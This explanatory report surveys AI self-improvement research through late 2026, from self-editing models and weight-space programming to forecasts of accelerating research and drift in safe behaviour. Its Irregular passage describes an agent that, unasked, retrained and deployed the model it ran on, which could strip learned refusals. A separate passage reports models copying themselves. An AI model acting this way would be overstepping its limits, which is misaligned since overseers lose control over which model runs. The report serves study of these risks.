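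Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, group the traditional remedies into three families. All three would work on the delivery model, but each has drawbacks. Rehearsal mixes old examples with new ones, which would lead the model to 15 and 5, but somebody has to store the old examples, which may be private. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It needs no stored data, but it can stop the model from learning the new lesson fully. The third family freezes the old weights and adds new ones, such as a correction of five minutes that applies only outside rush hour. This almost eliminates forgetting, but the model keeps growing, and old and new lessons help each other less.

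A large language model has the same problem across hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody can list everything it has learned in order to check what an update has damaged.

### A model that writes its own study notes

People who study for an exam often rewrite the textbook in their own words. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system developed at MIT that has a language model do something similar.

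1. The model reads a passage and writes notes on it, such as a list of facts that follow from the text.
2. Ordinary training software updates a copy of the model on those notes.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The model receives a reward for notes that led to better answers, and so learns to write more useful ones.

Before any of this, the 7-billion-weight model answered about 33% of the questions correctly. Training it directly on the passages made almost no difference. After the model had practiced writing notes for two rounds, training it on its own notes raised the score to 47%, slightly higher than training it on notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI. Good notes give the model more to learn from because they restate a fact in several ways and spell out what follows from it, while a passage usually states it once.

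SEAL is real continual learning in a small setting, because the changes are in the weights and they last. It also takes a lot of computation. Scoring one set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds, because the software had to train a copy of the model and then test it. During practice, somebody also had to supply questions with known answers. SEAL did not solve forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues trained the model on one passage after another, its answers about the earlier passages got worse.

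By early December 2026, no leading developer had announced a general-purpose public model that keeps changing its weights as people use it. The leading products learn during use only through the software around the model, mainly by saving memory files and instructions. A company could be privately testing a system that learns in more ambitious ways.

Updates between versions can come quickly, though. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) found that both models split text into tokens the same way Opus 4.8 did. This suggests that Anthropic kept training the same base model, although it could have pretrained a new one with the old vocabulary. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, the leading models' weights do not change during use, contrary to the premise that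 AI keeps learning. But a line of models that improves every couple of months may affect the world in much the same way as one that learns daily, except that each version stays fixed, so people can test it.

### Agents that rewrite their scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine, published in 2025 by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues, is the best-known experiment in which an agent rewrites its own code. Its name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which had to prove that a change would help before making it. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test and, borrowing an idea from evolution, kept many variants of the agent.

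The system starts with a simple coding agent, which is a language model whose weights stay fixed, with a few tools. In each round, the software picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that have done well or have produced few descendants. That agent studies a record of its own failures and changes its own code. The software then tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works. The archive matters because a change that looks useless at first can later prove necessary for a better one.

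After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, up from 20% for the original agent. SWE-bench uses real faults from software projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to generate several solutions and choose between them.

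These are large gains, but they came from using the same language model better. The process could not teach the model anything new, and people had fixed both the test and the procedure for selecting agents in advance. One run took about two weeks. Current models start from far higher scores on SWE-bench, so an agent today may have less to gain from similar changes to its tools.

### A large model that repairs a small one

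Changing a model's weights normally requires training. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, about a way to change them without training. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra inspect the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 800 million weights, and write code to change them. The Hindustan Times compared ordinary model design to natural selection and these edits to genetic engineering.

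When the small model reasoned through a maths problem, it usually repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. This happened in 85 of 96 answers in Astra's first trial, according to *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. Astra could read the model's weights in a Python session and test its edits on up to 50 batches of practice problems. It traced the repetition to a pattern that two of the model's 24 layers were writing into the model's internal state. It then changed 131,072 weights in those layers, or about 0.016% of the total. The successful session took around 20 hours, according to the Russian business site Инк.

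The edit raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33%.

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, worked out what Astra had done. If W is the block of weights that writes into the internal state, and u is a direction in that state (a particular combination of its numbers), the edit was

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

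Subtracting uuᵀW once would have removed these weights' output along u. The edit subtracted it six times, which turns an amount s into s − 6s = −5s, so it reversed the signal and made it five times as strong.

This is impressive, but less so than the jump in the score suggests. The MIT researchers themselves wrote that the edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out". Syed found that the unedited model scored 41% when he turned off its reasoning mode. When he limited answers to 4,096 tokens, he found that a few minutes of ordinary training on just 140 weights raised the score in reasoning mode from 15.4% to 39%. Astra's edit still beat his under the original limit, by 52.1% to 45.7%, and combining it with a weakened version of one of his edits gave 62.2%, so Astra had found something that his training had missed.

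Astra had much less success with a model that lacked this fault. Gemma 3 270M, a tiny Google model that rarely repeats itself, rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

Other researchers quickly repeated the main result. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same task, and it raised the small model's score from 6.7% to 58.1%. Claude used a different method, making the model's choice of words more random and changing how likely it was to write "Wait" or end its reasoning. Kundu found that the added randomness accounted for about a third of the gain, an effect anyone can get by changing a setting. He ran ten such experiments for $83 in fees, which suggests limits on computing power would do little to restrict this work.

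The Hindustan Times noted that Astra was also thousands of times larger than the models it edited. A model that can understand a much smaller one may still be unable to understand itself.

The MIT researchers also had Astra write entire small networks, without any training, to play simple video games. Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute reproduced this for Breakout. They found that Astra worked out a strategy, such as predicting where the ball will land, and translated it into weights. Two AI models could turn the finished network back into a short program that made the same move in all 49,189 tested positions.

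They then asked for a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task with no short set of rules. Astra's networks got about 50% right, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design and 82% for a method that compares each image with an average image of each digit. Language is much more like handwriting than like Breakout, since nobody has written down the rules for using it well. So for now, an AI is very unlikely to be able to write a capable successor's weights by hand, though it could still train one.

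### A model that edits itself

Two weeks after the MIT post, a team led from the University of Illinois reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) that a model could edit its own weights. The team used Qwen3.5 models of four sizes, the largest with 27 billion weights. They gave each model access to its own weights, its marked answers to practice problems, and tools for writing code and testing changes. The software blocked all ordinary training. A session allowed up to 20 test runs and 200 pieces of code.

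During a session, the model edits a second copy of its weights, while the weights it runs on stay fixed. This is a sensible precaution, because a bad edit to the running weights could leave the model unable to detect or undo the mistake.

The largest model also had trouble finishing its answers. In the main series of eight sessions, the software checked each proposed edit on reserved practice problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it. The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew in the other five. Fan and colleagues tested the results on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. The model scored 57.2% unedited, 61.3% with the edit from the second session, and 63.8% with the edit from the eighth. Both gains are far too large to be due to chance. The best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers ran out of tokens.

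Fan and colleagues correctly write that the model in use "only gets better" over the eight sessions, but every session started from the original weights, so the eighth did not build on the second. The gains of 4.0 and 6.6 points came from separate edits, and the researchers kept the latest one. Three edits of different quality would come out in rising order one time in six by chance.

In a separate test, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of numbers in one layer of a copy of the model with random noise, which reduced the copy's score to zero. They told the model only that some values had been corrupted. It found the faulty block, where one weight was 1,397 times the typical size, and capped the extreme values. The repaired copy scored 33%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged model. It would have scored 55% if the model had not also mistakenly changed 19 healthy blocks.

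The smaller models failed at everything. The one with 2 billion weights made no edits, and those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to themselves until they stopped working. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability appears as models get larger. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from a handful of sessions with one family of models. If they are right, the leading models, which are far larger, may already be better at this than any model outsiders have tested. Outsiders can't check because the companies don't release those models' weights.

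### An agent that retrained the model it ran on

In all these experiments, researchers asked for the change. The AI security company Irregular tested whether an agent would change its own model without being asked. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes an increasingly common setup in which an organisation runs one downloadable model on its own computers for several jobs. In the test, the same model powered a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained.

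The application turned plain-language requests into commands in a made-up query language called kelp. Since no model had been trained on kelp, the application got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries properly. The instructions did not mention training, but the agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, training tools, and the system that deployed new versions.

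The agent concluded that the problem was the model it shared with the application. It trained the model further and installed the new version. Both the application and any later copy of the agent then ran on that version, so the agent had changed itself as a side effect of fixing a bug.

Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to training tools and the model's weights, and less likely when the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models suggested retraining even when nothing in the task or the files hinted at it, but they were less reliable at completing the process and producing a working replacement.

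The experiment is artificial in that it used a language no model had seen. This made retraining a more reasonable idea than it is for most bugs, which have simpler causes. But organisations do ask models to work with private formats and in-house code. Irregular also showed that the retrained model could memorise sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the source, and that such retraining could remove a learned refusal.

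A manager might let an agent train models and install software updates, and each permission makes sense on its own. Together, they let the agent replace itself with a model it has trained, which the manager may never have considered. An organisation can prevent this fairly easily by requiring a person to approve any new weights before they go into service.

### Copying

Copying itself is technically simpler for an AI system than any of this. Researchers at Fudan University in China reported in December 2024 that two downloadable models, given access to their own files and tools for running commands, had created working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the separate skills that a model would need to spread on the open internet. The best models could do many of them but had trouble with others, such as passing identity checks and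 keeping copies running for long. Today's models are considerably more capable, so these results are probably a minimum.

### Which parts exist, and which have not compounded

Most parts of the scenario now exist in some form. AI has learned from most of the public written record. It can learn lasting new facts by training on its own notes, rewrite its scaffold, repair certain faults in weights, retrain the model it runs on, and copy itself. No publicly known system does all of these reliably. Premise 4 also requires the changes to compound, meaning that the improved system makes the next improvement and does it better than the old system would have.

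The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to showing that self-improvement can compound. Its agents improve themselves by writing code, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and it ended with lower scores. This is evidence of compounding, but only over 80 rounds and with one underlying model whose weights stayed fixed.

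The weight edits provide no such evidence. Astra did not become better at editing by repairing a smaller model. Fan and colleagues mention letting an edited model run the next session as future work. A good test would give the original and the edited model the same number of sessions on the same weights and compare the edits they produce. An edit that only helps a model finish its answers might make it a slightly better editor, but there is no reason to expect the gain to grow with each round of editing.

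Compounding also depends on a reliable way to tell which changes are improvements. Chen and colleagues' survey of self-improvement research found the strongest results where a formal checker judges the work and the weakest where a model judges its own. Without outside feedback, models that try to correct their own reasoning often make it worse. The survey also describes "scientific amnesia" in automated research, in which a system's results improve from one project to the next but it accumulates no knowledge of how to do research.

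These experiments are small compared with development at the leading AI companies, where models do a growing share of the work on their successors. Large-scale training can give a successor new abilities, which no edit to a finished model has done. If improvement is compounding anywhere, it is probably at these companies.

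## Would self-improvement speed up without limit?

Better models help a company build their successors sooner, but improvements also get harder to find, as Thorstad argued from the history of drug and chip development. Self-improvement speeds up only if the help from better models grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. Economists' standard model of research makes this comparison exact.

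### A growth model with one decisive number

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful work a company's AI software gets out of a given set of chips. Let S be the research effort that goes into raising it. In the standard model,

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice the growth, but it is usually lower because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces half as much growth once A has doubled.

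Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company buys no more chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so S rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of S, and adjusting the constant, gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research (r), is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the one before.

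If β is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table applies this formula to a company whose first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.76 times | 23 months |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 15 years |

On paper, the company with an r of 1.4 reaches infinite efficiency after about 25 months, but no real company could. A chip can perform only so many operations a second, so once the software wastes few of them, there is little left to gain and r falls. A large training run also takes weeks, however clever its designer. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that models can also deteriorate when they train on their own output. The practical question is how many times efficiency would double before r fell below 1. Even ten doublings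 in two years would leave people very little time to react.

Improvement can also be rapid with an r below 1. At 0.7, efficiency still grows eightfold in under two years, and companies keep buying chips, which adds research effort that the fixed-chip case leaves out.

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, have estimated r for older kinds of software with well-recorded histories. Their estimates fall on both sides of 1, at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a nonprofit research group, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2, and assumed that r would fall as software approached its limits. They concluded that once AI had fully automated AI research, there was about a 60% chance of more than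 three years' progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. These are careful guesses, but the wide range for r makes them very uncertain.

### The work that does not speed up

Suppose a research project takes a person 50 hours, and AI can do 45 hours of that work 50 times faster, in 54 minutes. The other five hours are unchanged, so the project takes 5.9 hours, which is about 8.5 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take five hours. Thorstad's bottleneck formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, therefore gives a maximum speedup of 10 times.

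Once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, people could not review the code fast enough, and employees had far more ideas for projects than the company could pursue. Claude now reviews proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic tested this review tool on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

The limit therefore rises as AI takes over more of the job. If AI also did half of the remaining five hours, the project would be about 14.5 times faster. Amdahl's law slows self-improvement only as long as people keep doing part of the work. Review is one of the last jobs they still do, and a company in a hurry can remove that bottleneck by checking less.

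### Whether ideas can replace chips

The fixed-chip case assumes that twice as many AI researchers means twice the research effort. That may be wrong, because testing new training methods also takes chips. If a company had a million AI researchers but only enough chips for 100 large experiments, many of the researchers would have to wait for results.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that progress in AI methods depends heavily on experiments, so more thinking without more chips would soon stop helping. Davidson replied in an essay for Forethought that better researchers would get more out of their experiments by choosing more promising ones, running them on small models and stopping failures early. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. He added that the largest training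 runs have grown faster than companies' supplies of chips, so companies can run fewer full-size experiments than they once could, yet progress has not slowed.

The answer depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. Suppose researchers and chips matter equally at first, and AI then provides unlimited researchers while the number of chips stays fixed. If σ is below 1, research effort can grow by at most a factor of

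2^(σ/(1−σ))

This ceiling is only 2 when σ is 0.5, but 16 when σ is 0.8 and 512 when σ is 0.9. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. A modest error in estimating σ can therefore change the forecast from a brief spurt to explosive growth.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on staff, pay and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the companies' mix of researchers and chips changed with their relative cost. σ came out at about 2.6 when they counted total computing power, which would mean researchers could easily replace chips. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the size of the leading models, σ was about zero, so extra researchers would be almost useless without extra chips.

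Both results come from the same companies. Choosing between them depends on whether findings from small experiments hold for large models, and researchers disagree about that. The data also come from a period when no company had close to a million AI researchers. Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI have since called for direct experiments, such as giving similar teams different amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover.

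A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives a small clue. The company asked its researchers, in separate questions, how much of their team's computing power and how much of its staff they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of computing power and 40% of staff. The researchers seem to find computing power harder to do without than colleagues, as one would expect if experiments are the scarcer resource. But they would still give up a lot of computing power, so they evidently think the agents can make up for some of the loss.

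### What Anthropic's internal figures measure

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent in early 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code is not always better. Research also involves work other than writing code.

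Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the program run as fast as possible while ensuring that it still passes the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This is a big improvement at a real research task, but the size of the speed-up depends on how wasteful the original program was, and Anthropic warns against assuming that real training would speed up by the same amount. Engineers have already spent years removing waste from the programs that train the largest models.

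Claude was less impressive at deciding what to do next. The company found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the choice of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

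Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so a score of 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. On a control set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A researcher in the middle of a project does not know which kind of moment it is, so Claude would be a safe replacement only if it also left good plans unchanged. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of progress, since the models were tested on the same moments.

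In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using about 800 hours of combined working time and $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

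Anthropic more recently reported that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development in September. Amdahl's law suggests that this is less than a quarter of the way to full RSI. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did all of it instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times faster. The actual speed-up could be larger because Claude also helps with the work it does not lead.

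### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled

The most thorough outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. They attributed 80% of it to AI, but that figure was only a guess.

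In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model reported a far larger gain, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals do not make the whole company equally fast. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR had also criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Even if the employees were right about their own work, Amdahl's law could still explain the gap between 12 and 2.

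The doubling depends on how analysts fit the trend. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable choices, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay refitted the graph and found that a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also matched the data quite well. Such a jump could come from training a much larger model, without much research help from AI.

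*nostalgebraist's Shortform* gives a better explanation. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started large-scale training on reasoning tasks. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's similar speedup came a year later and may be due to the same change in training methods. If so, each company has sped up once, and there is no sign yet of continued acceleration.

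METR had evidence that its critics lacked, including the scores of unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that these scores rule out a simple jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. They don't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, which also predicts a lasting change in slope. The redacted evidence about what caused the speed-up might settle the question. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

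METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data. It found none that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident and had changed its mind several times during the assessment, according to Infobae. The supporting analysis is redacted, so outsiders cannot use this finding to settle the argument about chips. In a companion review, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research in July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

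### Faster falls in pretraining loss

OpenAI's data on perplexity show a sharper break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its base models since GPT-3.5. Loss, the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The annual fall in perplexity itself went from about 2% to about 14%. Ordinary scaling laws predict instead that such gains get smaller as models grow.

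This may have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user, gw, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger base models, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of human research at once and use chips it had already bought. The data fit this account well. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, so there was a lot of delayed progress to recover.

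He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but the sample of text was small. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan objected, and that is where OpenAI's models made most of their progress between 2023 and 2025. If loss keeps falling this quickly through 2027, the catch-up explanation will become much harder to defend.

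### Long tasks in tests and in real work

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The doubling time had earlier been about seven months, then about four, so the trend has sped up. Individual estimates are noisy, though, so the difference between 4 and 3.6 months may mean little. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of a model whose horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

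Progress on tasks without checkable answers is slower. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its employees judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding which test is worth building is similar to deciding which research is worth doing, so the failure at test design matters more for self-improvement than its small scale suggests.

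Data from inside companies also look less dramatic than the time horizons. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them.

On this evidence, the task length at which agents succeed half the time is under four hours in OpenAI's own research, compared with as much as 27 hours in METR's tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, and that forecasts built on benchmarks have misled people. He is right that forecasts should use the lower figures where they exist, because companies' agents will have to deal with unclear instructions, unfamiliar code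 and colleagues to consult. But a success rate that doubles in seven months shows that agents are still improving.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about quality in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met its standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be particularly harmful in a system that judges its own changes.

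Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, even though AI was writing most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the company's trend, but DeepMind credited this to more computing power and investment in the organisation. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

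Seven weeks or less is a short time for a real change of that size. Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely to mean any case of AI helping to build AI. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements. It also shows that a company can have AI write most of its code without getting noticeably faster, so Anthropic's 80% figure alone is poor evidence of acceleration.

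### Why faster progress does not reveal r

These figures make it likely that AI was improving faster in 2026 than in 2024, partly because of help from AI. They do not show whether r is above 1, because progress can speed up for a while even if r is 1 or lower.

Suppose β is 1 and λ is 0.7, which makes r equal to 0.7. Over some period, AI goes from doing very little of a company's research to doing a lot of it. This raises total research effort tenfold while software efficiency doubles. The growth rate changes by a factor of

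10^0.7 × 2^(−1) ≈ 2.5

Progress is now two and a half times as fast, a bigger acceleration than METR's main estimate for Anthropic, even though r is only 0.7. But AI can take over people's research jobs only once. After that, research effort on a fixed set of chips grows only in proportion to efficiency, and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last.

The companies are in the middle of such a change. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Such a steep rise in research effort should produce some acceleration, whatever the value of r.

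To estimate r, researchers would need to measure both software efficiency and all the effort that went into improving it, including people, AI agents and experiments. Time horizons and index scores do not measure efficiency, and a ten-point gain on an index may be a small improvement at one level and a huge one at another. The best evidence that r was above 1 would be software efficiency doubling in less and less time after AI had taken over nearly all the research, with the number of chips held constant. Nobody can observe that yet, and once someone can, there might be little time left to act. People who want rules in place before an explosion therefore cannot wait for a good estimate of r, and those who doubt the explosion have no such estimate to cite either.

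### The forecast for 2027

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives the AI Futures Project's shortest forecast since METR's report on Anthropic. All six authors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, even the author with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

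METR's report was the largest single reason for the change. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). A straight-line projection of recent progress in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, puts the arrival of the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. This projection assumes no further acceleration, so the forecast could come true even if r is below 1, but what happens afterward depends much more on r.

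Lifland and colleagues' other method used a simulation with many uncertain settings. They kept only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, and these had a median date of February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. Before METR's report, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of the simulation. Keeping only the histories that pass such an unlikely test favours extreme settings, when the simulation itself may be at fault. They looked for the reason it had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

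Simpler methods gave dates between the middle of 2027 and the middle of 2028. One of them extrapolates from employees' estimates of their own productivity, which METR considers very weak evidence. The methods also share much of their data, which comes from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If nostalgebraist is right that a change in training methods caused most of the acceleration, several of these forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

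Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. That estimate seems closer to what the evidence supports. In the typical history that survived the group's filter, AI had the research taste of an average human researcher by September 2026, but neither Epoch AI nor METR found anything like that when they tested public models two months later. The leading companies have better models that outsiders have not tested, so a superhuman researcher in 2027 is still a serious possibility.

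## Do safe behaviour and human oversight survive repeated self-modification?

If AI takes over most AI research in the next year or two, a company's models could go through dozens of updates in the time now between two releases. Premise 5 of the argument is that the resulting system may have aims that people did not choose and cannot correct. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the aims to be wrong from the start. But a system that starts out well behaved can also come to behave worse as people update it or it updates itself, a problem known as alignment drift.

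### How ordinary training weakens safe behaviour

A model can drift even when its training data is good. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to refuse to help poison someone, then trains it further on thousands of medical exam questions. None of the questions is about refusing, so the chatbot may forget to refuse, just as the delivery model forgot about rainy rush hours. The company may not notice because the chatbot's exam scores are going up.

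In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured this in three small downloadable models. They trained each model on general instructions, then school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. After each stage they gave it harmful requests from a standard list. The table shows how often the requests succeeded, averaged over the four stages.

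| Model | Ordinary training | Training on selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 36.7% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 44.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 16.6% | 6.0% |

Before any of this training, the rates for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 were only about 2% and 3%.

The selected examples were the fifth of the data that changed the weights by a moderate amount. The examples that changed them most did the most damage. Many of those had one-word answers where the model would have written a paragraph, so learning them undid some of its earlier training in how to respond. Part of the improvement came from training on less data, since a random fifth also lowered the rates, to 31%, 32% and 12%. Selecting examples took about 51% more computation, and all three models still had some risk.

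To define drift, Bach and colleagues use an idea from earlier research, the "safety basin". A model's weights can change somewhat in any direction before it stops refusing harmful requests, but at the edge of this region its safety collapses suddenly. A score called VISAGE estimates the size of the region. Researchers nudge the weights in 100 random directions, measure how often harmful requests then succeed, and average how far the results fall short of 100%. Drift after t updates is the loss of this score:

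drift(t) = VISAGE(θ₀) − VISAGE(θₜ)

where θ₀ stands for the original weights and θₜ for the weights after t updates. Training Qwen2.5 on 3,000 random examples of harmless instructions cut its score from 78.5 to 57.0, a drift of 21.5 points.

This is a useful early warning, because a model can lose much of its margin while it still refuses nearly everything. But it measures only refusals, and a model could refuse every harmful request and still pursue an aim its developers never intended. A low drift score is therefore little evidence about premise 5's more serious claim.

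### A hundred updates at 99%

Suppose each update has a 99% chance of preserving some safety property, such as refusing to help make weapons. If the updates are independent, the chance that the property survives 100 of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

For safe behaviour and human oversight to have a 99% chance of surviving 100 updates, each update would need about a 99.99% chance of preserving them. Few safety tests can establish a figure that high, because testers would need to observe tens of thousands of comparable updates to see even a handful of failures.

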